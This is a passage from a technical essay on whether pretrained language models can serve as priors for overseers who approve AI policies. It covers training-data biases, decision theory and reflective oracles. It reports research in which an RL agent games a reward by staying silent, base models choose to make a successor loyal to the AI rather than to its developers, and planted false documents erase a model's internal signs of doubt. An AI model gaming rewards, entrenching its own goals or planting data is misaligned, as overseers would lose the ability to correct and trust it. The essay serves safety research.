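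With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty reply was scored as neutral, which gave half the full score. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With the smaller budget, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original teacher better than the trained one in 89% of comparisons for the larger budget and 85% for the smaller.

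A budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that Mixtral would produce in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them. Doubling the conversation's length with the same budget did not make silence less frequent, which suggests that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

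The experiment is limited because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian, the reward was crude, and the result was rudeness rather than disaster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test their claim that the highest-scoring policies tend to be simple. But it does support the central step of their argument, that an optimiser can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show.

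### Pessimism and mentors

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the people it imitates act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. Its probabilities usually add up to less than one, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The set can be made very likely to include the true hypothesis. When it does, an agent's divergence from the people is no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

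The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows a practical way to run the method. Several trained networks could serve as an approximate set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, because all the networks might fail to account for the same possibility.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent's expectations about the world pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal prior also allows a very low reward of $-L$. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can expect is $-1$ or less. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of the bad outcome is enough for the mentor to take over.

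The kind of hypothesis that caused trouble for the imitator is useful here. The prior includes worlds that look normal until some event $E$ happens and then give a reward of $-L$ forever. Past experience cannot rule these worlds out, and they have fairly high weight if $E$ is simple. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, for some constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. Mentors also take over at random to explore, but less and less often, and the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor at almost all times.

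The guarantee requires a very large $L$, more than $2^{100}$ for a disaster that takes 100 bits to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent is not computable, avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones, and might build a successor that lacks its restraint.

Suwandi calculates that an agent using a trained model instead of the ideal prior must raise its threshold by $(L+1)b$, where $b$ is the bound on the value error from the table above, to be sure of deferring whenever the ideal agent would. With $L=999$ and $b=0.002$, the threshold rises from $-1$ to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. Even with perfect coverage, keeping $b$ below 0.002 requires a gap of less than about 0.00001 bits.

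Deferral also fits poorly with updateless judgment. Omega's request for $100 is new and easy to describe, so a handcuffed agent with a large enough $L$ would defer to a mentor who can see that the coin landed tails. If the mentor would refuse, Omega predicts this and pays nothing on heads. An overseer who wants the policy worth $4,950 therefore needs mentors who would pay the $100.

### Searching less and training on better data

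A simpler precaution is to consider fewer policies. In Suwandi's example with 20 choices, a planner that compares 1,000 random sequences has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including the misjudged one. But it is hard to know when to stop searching. Tian and colleagues found that 11 rounds were best for the door task by running every plan in a simulator that was always right, but an overseer deciding on a one-off deployment has no such simulator.

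Tian and colleagues did better with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer the agent's actions from the states the model predicted, then penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate on the door task from 39% to 76%, compared with 56% from the best stopping point, and the planner could still run all 30 rounds.

The most direct remedy is to train on more data from the situations that matter. If developers devote 1% of training to an important family of sources, the shifted-prior theorem applies with $C=100$, however rare the family was before. The bound for our one-in-a-million source then falls from about 16,600 bits to 12, provided training still reaches a gap of 0.01 bits on the new mix. Li and Teng also suggest changing the training objective. If it penalises the square of each sequence's log loss, for example, the penalty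 for rare sources grows with the square root of $\eta/w$, where $\eta$ is now the excess in the new objective.

Suwandi points out that the data must contain episodes in which agents follow the policies in question, in addition to descriptions of unusual worlds. If 1% of episodes concern Omega-like games and agents follow the paying policy in 10% of those, the coverage factor for that combination is at most 1,000. Adding more games of the same kind would not help with a policy that no agent in the data follows.

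But targeted data also change the prior, which matters more for policy approval than for ordinary prediction. Raising a family's share of the data from $2^{-20}$ to 1% makes it about 10,500 times as probable in the mixture that the model approximates. As with No-mega, an updateless agent cannot correct for this later. The overseer would have to ask the model about each kind of world separately and combine the answers using weights chosen some other way.

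### Nobody knows the gap for a deployed model

All these calculations assume a value for $\eta$, which nobody knows for any deployed language model. As Suwandi notes, neither low loss on a test set nor coming close to the best model of a particular type establishes that the gap is small.

The gap also adds up over an episode. A model that lost only 0.001 bits per token compared with the ideal mixture would have a gap of 10 bits after 10,000 tokens. The square-root term would then be about 1.9 even with perfect coverage, so the bound would allow any error. Suwandi proves that, for a mixture that includes every computable sequence, the gap of any fixed computable predictor grows at least in proportion to the episode's length.

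The bounds describe worst cases, so a model with a large gap might still judge most policies well. The constructions that reach these bounds concentrate all the error in one place, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would do that. But a search over policies can partly act as an adversary, because it looks for whatever errors exist. Suwandi suggests studying small artificial worlds in which researchers can calculate every probability and policy value exactly, to see how close trained networks come to the worst case.

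## What biases would the training data bring?

The Bayesian mixture, which the calculations about the amortization gap treat as the ideal, has faults of its own because it weights sources by their frequency in the training data. Even with no gap, a base model (one trained only on next-token prediction) would predict what people write, and people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen.

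Let $t$ be the real frequency of some outcome, and suppose people are $r$ times as likely to write about a case that ends that way. The outcome's frequency among written cases is then

$$\frac{rt}{rt+1-t}.$$

If 1% of projects of some kind fail and failures are 40 times as likely to get written up, 29% of the written cases are failures. If a success is worth 1 and a failure −10, a policy of starting such a project has an expected value of 0.89 at the real failure rate and about −2.2 at the rate in the written cases. A perfect predictor of text would therefore lead the overseer to reject a good policy.

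### Does training favour the truth?

Next-token training can reward a model for tracking what is true. In the toy setting of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), each training example contains two statements, and random noise corrupts either both or neither. A model that recognises the first statement as false can better predict the second. Real text is similar to the extent that reliable writers tend to stay reliable. But the same training also rewards a model for continuing a false passage with more falsehoods.

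Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small Transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model gave the correct solution more than 49%.

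One consistent rule of a different kind was an exception, with 56% for the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. The models are also tiny. Still, the main result is a reason to worry about the biases that matter most here, because stereotypes and popular theories are usually consistent errors.

### Likely wording and correct answers

Language models often do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), reasoning that a system trained to predict the next word should be sensitive to the probability of its answer even when only one answer is correct.

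Shift ciphers are a good test because they move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so decoding works the same way for ordinary and unusual messages. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on these ciphers. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable wording and 47% of those with the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

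Newer tests measure how well models reason about probability. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on problems with counterintuitive answers. Step-by-step reasoning generally helped, but misleading suggestions lowered even strong models' scores. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most of the 29 models tested leaned towards either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, and only nine met a minimum standard of competence. Writing a negation with a prefix (as in "improbable") instead of "not" (as in "not probable") changed the results by up to 64 percentage points.

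A model that leans towards "yes" will approve a policy when the overseer asks whether to approve it, and reject the same policy when asked whether to reject it. Asking both ways exposes this error. A preference for familiar answers is harder to catch. Paying Omega $100 after losing a coin toss sounds like a mistake, and the argument for paying depends on a branch that didn't happen. A model that falls back on the usual advice about giving money to strangers would forecast a rejection. The risk is probably greatest if the overseer reads next-token probabilities directly from a base model, because the model can't reason before answering.

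### How would anyone measure a model's prior?

Since nobody can inspect a model's prior directly, researchers infer it from the model's answers. One method is iterated in-context learning. For example, the researcher shows the model a few coin tosses and asks it to guess the coin's bias, then simulates new tosses with the guessed bias, shows them to a fresh copy of the model, and repeats.

Suppose that the model draws each guess $h'$ at random from its posterior distribution given the data $d$. If the previous guess $h$ followed the prior, so will the next one:

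$$\sum_d\Big[\sum_h p(h)\,p(d\mid h)\Big]\,p(h'\mid d)=\sum_d p(d)\,p(h'\mid d)=p(h').$$

Under mild conditions, the chain settles into this distribution wherever it starts, so a long run of guesses reveals the prior. The researcher can then compare the prior with human guesses or real frequencies.

But the method fails if the model outputs its best estimate instead of a random draw. Suppose its prior is flat, so its best estimate is the share of heads in the sample. Sooner or later a sample comes out all heads or all tails. The model then outputs 100% or 0%, and the chain is stuck producing identical samples. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model's prior favors coins that always land on the same side.

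*Failure to Mix* (2025) provides evidence that current models behave like this. In its tests, five models were asked to produce answers in set proportions. In one case they were supposed to answer "0" 60% of the time, but all five answered "0" almost every time. The order of the options also affected the answers.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) takes a more direct approach, comparing the probabilities that models and people attach to words. Models attach higher probabilities to hedges such as "unlikely" than people do. Asking the models to explain their answers made them more consistent but did not remove the bias. The pattern did not depend on a model's size or on alignment training, which suggests that the models learned it from how probability words occur in pretraining text.

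This matters for systems like DeLLMa, which collect a model's beliefs in words. Suppose a policy is worth 1 if it works and −4 if it fails. The model estimates a 30% chance of failure and describes failure as "unlikely", which the overseer reads as 15%. The overseer then values the policy at +0.25 and approves it, although the model's estimate implies a value of −0.5.

### Languages, cultures and periods

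A base model's default assumptions come from the most common kind of writing in its training data. Suppose that 98% of the documents about some type of contract come from countries where courts enforce it 90% of the time, and 2% from a country where courts enforce it 40% of the time. If the prompt does not mention a country, a good predictor of text gives enforcement a probability of 89%. An overseer in the 40% country might then approve a policy that relies on contracts that courts there usually don't enforce.

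Naming the country in the prompt corrects the weights, but it does not add knowledge the model lacks. As the results on rare sources showed, training allows much larger errors on a source that contributes 2% of the data than on one that contributes 98%.

Historical periods raise the same difficulty, which is probably why a modern model did worse when Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in the style of the 1800s. The same is probably true of languages and dialects with little text online, so an overseer who writes in one of them may get a less reliable verdict on the same policy.

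### Stories and commentary about AI

An overseer who evaluates policies for AI systems will often need forecasts of how AI systems behave. Much of the text on this subject is fiction or speculation, and a good deal of it describes bad outcomes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most documents about AI, using a keyword list that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behave badly and well, respectively, which made up about 1% of the training data.

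The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a series of choices. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The researchers had written training documents about the situations in the first group of questions but not about those in the second.

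| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence, because thousands of training documents matched each question in the first group. In the last column, stories of good behaviour had a very large effect, while stories of bad behaviour had none, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

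Differences this large could easily decide whether an overseer approves a policy. Suppose that giving an AI some independent authority is worth 1 if it behaves well and −2 if it does not. If the overseer uses the first column as the forecast of misbehaviour, the policy is worth −0.35 under the model trained on ordinary text, +0.07 with text about AI removed, and +0.73 with the favourable stories added. None of these forecasts is known to be correct, because the scenarios are invented and have no true rate of misbehaviour. The discouraging text also includes technical research on real systems that cheat or deceive, as well as fiction.

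The effect on finished products is less clear. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, then tested them with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained on favourable stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

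OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat the result on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same documents and then taught it to reason with reinforcement learning. On the original multiple-choice questions, the two kinds of story still had opposite effects, though smaller ones. Their effects did not differ consistently in realistic conversations and agentic tasks. In conversations, models trained on either kind of story were at least as well aligned as those trained without the stories, possibly because the stories made the whole topic more prominent.

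These findings are compatible because the first is mainly about what a base model predicts, and the second is about how a system acts after a lot of further training. An overseer who uses a base model's forecasts has more reason to worry about the first.

### Newcomb-like problems

Omega's games resemble Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, or "one-boxing". Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already inside.

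Experts disagree about the answer to Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39% two-boxing, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* puts the figures at 21% and 73%. In a 2013 survey on LessWrong, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. LessWrong is a small community, but its members have written a great deal about the problem online.

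On decision theory problems, language models mostly give the answers favored on LessWrong. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a forum post from June 2025, reports that every model tested took one box. A commenter noticed that some of the answers called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong writers do and most philosophers would not. *Every Major LLM Is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder* repeats the test with models from early 2026 and adds the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which smoking is harmless but is a sign of a hidden disease. The models one-box but also choose to smoke, which evidential decision theory in its simplest form advises against. That combination fits functional decision theory, which LessWrong writers developed.

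DTBench, a set of 537 questions mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, tests skill and opinion separately. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 ask what the model itself favours. The best models no longer lack skill. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly. Other models may still be better at applying one theory than another. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, generated many variations on decision-theory problems and found 93.8% accuracy on questions about evidential theory but only 48.7% on causal theory.

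More capable models also tend to favour evidential theory more. Perhaps they understand the arguments better, or have absorbed more of LessWrong writers' views. Only the second would be a bias from the training data. Training otherwise identical models with and without LessWrong text, as Tice and colleagues did for text about AI, would help separate the two explanations.

The effect on an overseer depends on how they use the model. If it forecasts their verdict, a bias towards one-boxing could make it predict that they would approve of paying Omega when they firmly oppose it. If it forecasts outcomes and the overseer does the arithmetic, that bias matters less, and the effect depends on the probability the model assigns to an agent's choice matching a prediction or a copy's choice.

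*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each was told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%.

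Some of the models seemed to respond to the wording more than to the evidence. Three cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were pure noise. An overseer who calls two AI systems "similar" in a prompt could therefore make cooperation look more likely than the facts justify, and approve a policy that depends on it.

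### Machine-written and planted text

Newer training data contain more and more text written by earlier models, which can exaggerate the frequency of outcomes to which those models already gave the highest probability. Suppose human authors describe an outcome as happening in 60% of cases, while models that always choose the most likely ending describe it as happening in all of them. If models write 30% of the corpus, the outcome's frequency in the corpus rises to 72%. A policy worth 1 if the outcome happens and −2 if it does not would then have an expected value of +0.16 instead of −0.2, so the overseer would approve it.

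Even a small amount of such text can matter. The stories in Tice and colleagues' experiment were all machine-written and made up only 1% of the data, but they changed the models' choices a great deal. The dice study also suggests that wrong arguments written by one model are especially persuasive to other models, probably because the models share a style. Errors could therefore spread from one developer's models to another's.

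Someone might also plant false text to get a particular policy approved. Krestnikov's result suggests that training offers little protection if the false documents agree with each other. Training on false documents can also remove a model's internal signs of doubt, so it isn't safe to rely on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a probe to measure, from a model's internal activity, whether the model represents a statement as false. The probe averaged 0.53 for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. After the model was trained on documents that asserted one of the false facts, the reading for that fact also fell to 0.01, although the model still showed clear signs of doubt about other false facts.

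Planted text is a particular problem for an updateless overseer, because once the overseer has fixed the model, learning that some training documents were fake does not change the prior. The overseer would need to have approved in advance a policy that responds to such discoveries.

### What does post-training change?

Developers of the most capable systems rarely release the base models, so outsiders usually have access only to versions trained further to follow instructions, reason and behave well. This training can distort probabilities even when the base model was well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time.

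The formula for staying close to a reference model shows how. Suppose that a base model correctly gives tails a probability of 55%. Developers then reward it with one point for each correct guess, so that guessing tails earns 0.55 points on average and guessing heads earns 0.45. With a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, the odds of answering "tails" rise by a factor of

$$e^{(0.55-0.45)/0.1}=e\approx 2.72,$$

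which makes its probability 77%. The evidence about the coin is the same as before, but guessing the likelier side earns more points. If the overseer treats the new frequency of "tails" as a forecast in Omega's game with the $150 prize, the value of paying falls from +$12.50 to −$42. This may be part of the reason why models fail to produce answers in requested proportions.

In principle, the remedy is to have the model state a probability and reward it with the log score, which is highest on average when the stated probability is accurate. But stated probabilities can be inconsistent with one another. Cooper and colleagues also test for this, for instance by checking whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The best models are still well short of perfect consistency.

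If a model's probabilities are inconsistent, a verdict can depend on how the overseer divides up the outcomes. Suppose that a model assigns a policy a 10% chance of failure, but assigns an 8% chance to failure through a cyberattack and a 6% chance to failure for any other reason. If the policy is worth 1 when it works and −7 when it fails, its expected value is +0.2 by the first estimate and −0.12 by the sum of the other two.

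Further training can also change what a model asserts without changing what it represents internally. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to assert false claims, either by instructing them to or with documents describing a world in which the claims were true. Some continued to represent the truth internally while asserting the opposite, and these tended to be the most misaligned in other ways. An overseer who asks such a model for a forecast gets what it asserts, which may differ from the information it uses elsewhere.

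A model's opinions about decision theory can shift as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played against copies of itself. In each game, it could give up one point so that its copy would get two. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its expected average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

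This procedure always favours defecting. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Yet if all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, and if all defect, each scores 0. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's 130 opinion questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and only two changed the other way.

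The new view also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 trials before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training. Developers are unlikely to train on exactly this game, and the researchers do not know how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

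A small amount of further training can outweigh a much larger amount of earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often. Asking a model about its principles may therefore reveal little about the forecasts or choices it will produce.

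Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical training examples and found that they could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Some properties seem more stable, such as the program-length scores of two of the model families that Zenil and colleagues tested. But without the base model, an outsider cannot tell which of a product's expectations came from human writing and which came from the developer. Genewein and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the prior itself and may fit it too closely to a narrow set of tasks, whereas a prompt only updates the existing prior.

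### Would an overseer want some of these biases?

Bias towards human ways of thinking can be useful. Policy approval uses the overseer's own beliefs, and a model trained on human writing is likely to be closer to those than Solomonoff's prior is. Such a model already contains a great deal of information about families, courts and weather. Solomonoff's prior is also biased, in a way that depends on which universal machine somebody chooses. With a pretrained model, a person can at least read a sample of the training data to look for biases.

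This is a good reason to prefer a pretrained model to a universal prior, but it doesn't justify every bias in the text. People write to entertain, persuade and warn, so even a perfect model of human writing would not be a model of human belief. The owner of a firm that runs the projects in the first example would not believe that 29% of them fail, no matter how many articles describe failures. The people who write most about a subject may also be quite unlike the overseer, as the difference between LessWrong and professional decision theorists shows.

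A reasonable test, and one that a considered prior requires, is whether the overseer would keep a belief after learning where it came from. Suppose an overseer learns that text about AI raised a model's forecast of misbehaviour from 31% to 45%. They would probably want to keep the part of the increase that comes from experiments on real systems and drop the part that comes from films. The keyword filter in Tice and colleagues' experiment removed both kinds of text, so it could not make that distinction.

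### Can an overseer correct the biases?

Developers can change the mix of training data, as Li and Teng suggest for rare sources. Tice and colleagues found that adding favourable documents in the last 10% or so of training gave most of the benefit, but lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. It is hard to know how much weight to give each source. The forecast of misbehaviour was 9%, 31%, 45% or 51% depending on the mix, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. Developers couldn't choose the mix by checking its forecast unless they already knew the right figure, in which case they wouldn't need the forecast.

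Averaging several models requires less judgment. By the usual regret bound, an average of ten models' probabilities for whole sequences loses at most 3.3 bits compared with the best of them. But averaging only cancels errors that the models do not share. If $n$ models' errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $c$ with each other, the average has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

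With $\sigma=0.10$, averaging ten models whose errors are independent would reduce the error to 0.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.074, and it cannot fall below 0.071 no matter how many models the overseer adds. Averaging does not reduce a bias that pushes every model in the same direction. It should therefore help with quirks such as the similarity scores at which different models start to cooperate, but not with one-boxing, where nearly all the models agree, or with other opinions they learned from the same web pages.

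Where there are good records, an overseer can correct the model's probabilities directly. In the example at the start, failures were 40 times as likely as successes to be written up. Suppose the model gives a project a 60% chance of failure, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the odds by 40 gives 0.0375 to 1, or a probability of 3.6%. The value of starting the project rises from −5.6 to +0.6, so the overseer approves it.

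This calculation assumes that whether anyone writes about a project depends only on how it ended. If writers also prefer colourful projects, and colourful failures most of all, a single correction factor will be wrong for both colourful and dull projects. An updateless overseer also has to choose carefully which records to use when making this correction, because it can legitimately use the general frequency of tails but not the result of Omega's toss.

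Most importantly, the method needs a track record. Insurers and statistical agencies have one for fires and business failures, and forecasters can build one for elections. No such record exists for AI systems in positions that no AI system has held before, so an overseer could not use this method to choose between the 45% and the 9% in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

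## Can a pretrained model stand in for a reflective prior?

Many of the situations without a track record involve other predictors. A new AI system may deal with systems that forecast its behaviour, and some of them may run on the same model the overseer used to approve it. A reflective prior is meant for such situations because it gives weight to worlds containing reasoners who use that same prior. "Reflective" can also describe a considered prior, meaning beliefs that someone has reached after long reflection. A pretrained model might stand in for either kind, but so far only the first has a mathematical theory.

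### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has a prior over the strategies that the others might be using. If each prior gives some probability to the others' actual strategies (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict each other, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

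*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a short list of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A Bayesian facing one of these strategies cooperates until the other player seems too likely to defect soon, then defects forever, so its own strategy is also on the list. But if the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer on it.

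Adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem, because the list has to be complete from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that once player 2 takes player 1's new strategy into account, player 2's best response may change to a strategy that player 1 has not considered. If player 1 adds that strategy, player 1's best response may change too, and so on.

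Solomonoff's prior has the same gap. It covers every computable world but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses may not include a world containing someone who uses it. Extending the hypotheses to everything a program can approximate from below adds Solomonoff's mixture, but not AIXI, the agent that plans with such a mixture. Two AIXI agents in the same world would each give that world zero weight, so the usual regret bound would not apply to either.

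### An oracle that answers questions about itself

A program can predict another program by simulating it, but if each simulates the other, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult for answers they could not compute.

A reflective oracle $O$ takes a program $T$ and a number $p$, and reports whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $T$ may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

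The last rule is what prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks about itself and then does the opposite:

$$T:\ \text{output } 1-O(T,\tfrac12).$$

Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so $r$ would be 1 and $T$ would never output 1, a contradiction. If $1-r$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0 and $T$ would always output 1, another contradiction. Therefore $r=1/2$, which means $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer.

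An overseer can use this to evaluate policies that try to outwit a predictor. Suppose that in Omega's original game an agent asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to pay, then does the opposite. By the same argument, it pays half the time. If Omega consults the oracle on the same question and awards the $10,000 after a yes, the policy is worth

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times(-100)+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times10{,}000=+2{,}475.$$

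The contrary policy therefore has a definite value, half that of always paying.

Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem by letting every hypothesis consult the oracle. They show that a Bayesian mixture over all such programs is itself a program of this kind. So is an agent that plans with the mixture. Suppose it can take action $a$ or $b$, with expected values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

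$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(a)-V(b)\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $a$. The oracle can answer at random only if the two actions are equally good. A world with several of these agents is therefore among the hypotheses of each.

No algorithm computes a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on one. The algorithm writes approximate answers to the first few questions, runs the programs for a limited time to look for contradictions, and then either extends the list or changes an earlier answer. As with Solomonoff's prior, nobody can tell how close the current guesses are.

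The 2016 paper focused on agents that explore by Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. It did not fully prove a solution for the ordinary Bayesian players that Kalai and Lehrer had studied. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives that proof for repeated games whose rules the players know.

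A grain of truth is not enough to ensure good play if the players do not know the rules. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. Each player is almost sure, wrongly, that any departure from its routine would end its rewards forever, so neither tries one. An overseer who judged policies from such a prior would reject every improvement, even though the prior was reflective.

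### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that, unlike AIXI, have hypotheses about whole universes, which generate both their observations and their actions. They build a predictor for these agents called a reflective universal inductor. In simplified notation, it satisfies

$$\rho(x)=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M^{\rho}(x),$$

where $M$ runs over programs, $w_M$ is a program's prior weight, and $\lambda_M^{\rho}(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$ if it can ask questions about $\rho$. The definition is circular because $\rho$ appears on both sides. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one solution exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's. Its predictions converge on the right ones in any universe that one of these programs generates.

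This predictor is closer to Solomonoff's than a mixture built with a reflective oracle. When a program never finishes, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to either output, whereas this predictor leaves it out. In exchange, the programs must limit how many questions they ask for each bit of output, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time. All the agents must also use the same prior weights.

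Agents of this kind can learn to cooperate with copies of themselves, as an example from Meulemans and colleagues shows. Two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each caring only about the current round. Each gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that someone drew the other's strategy independently from a list. Let $m_k$ be the share of the list, by prior weight, that would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against a player who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

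$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose that a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two, as in the experiment with Kimi. These agents treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, so choosing to cooperate raises the probability that the other will cooperate by exactly the probability that the other is a copy. Cooperating has the higher expected score once the probability of a copy is above 1/2. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k$ halves with each round, this probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and then 0.64, so the agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards.

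If strategies that always defect make up at least a ninth of the list, the probability never rises above 1/2 and the agents defect forever. In both cases the agents' experience fits their beliefs, so an overseer could not tell from it which prior to use.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours a large $\alpha$. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a world with two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while a world with two unrelated agents of the same size takes about 2,000. They prove that Solomonoff's weights create some dependence between an agent's actions and its environment for any universal machine. But the theorem does not determine how large $\alpha$ should be for two particular AI systems, and the weights a language model assigns come from its training data instead of program length.

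### Is there only one reflective prior?

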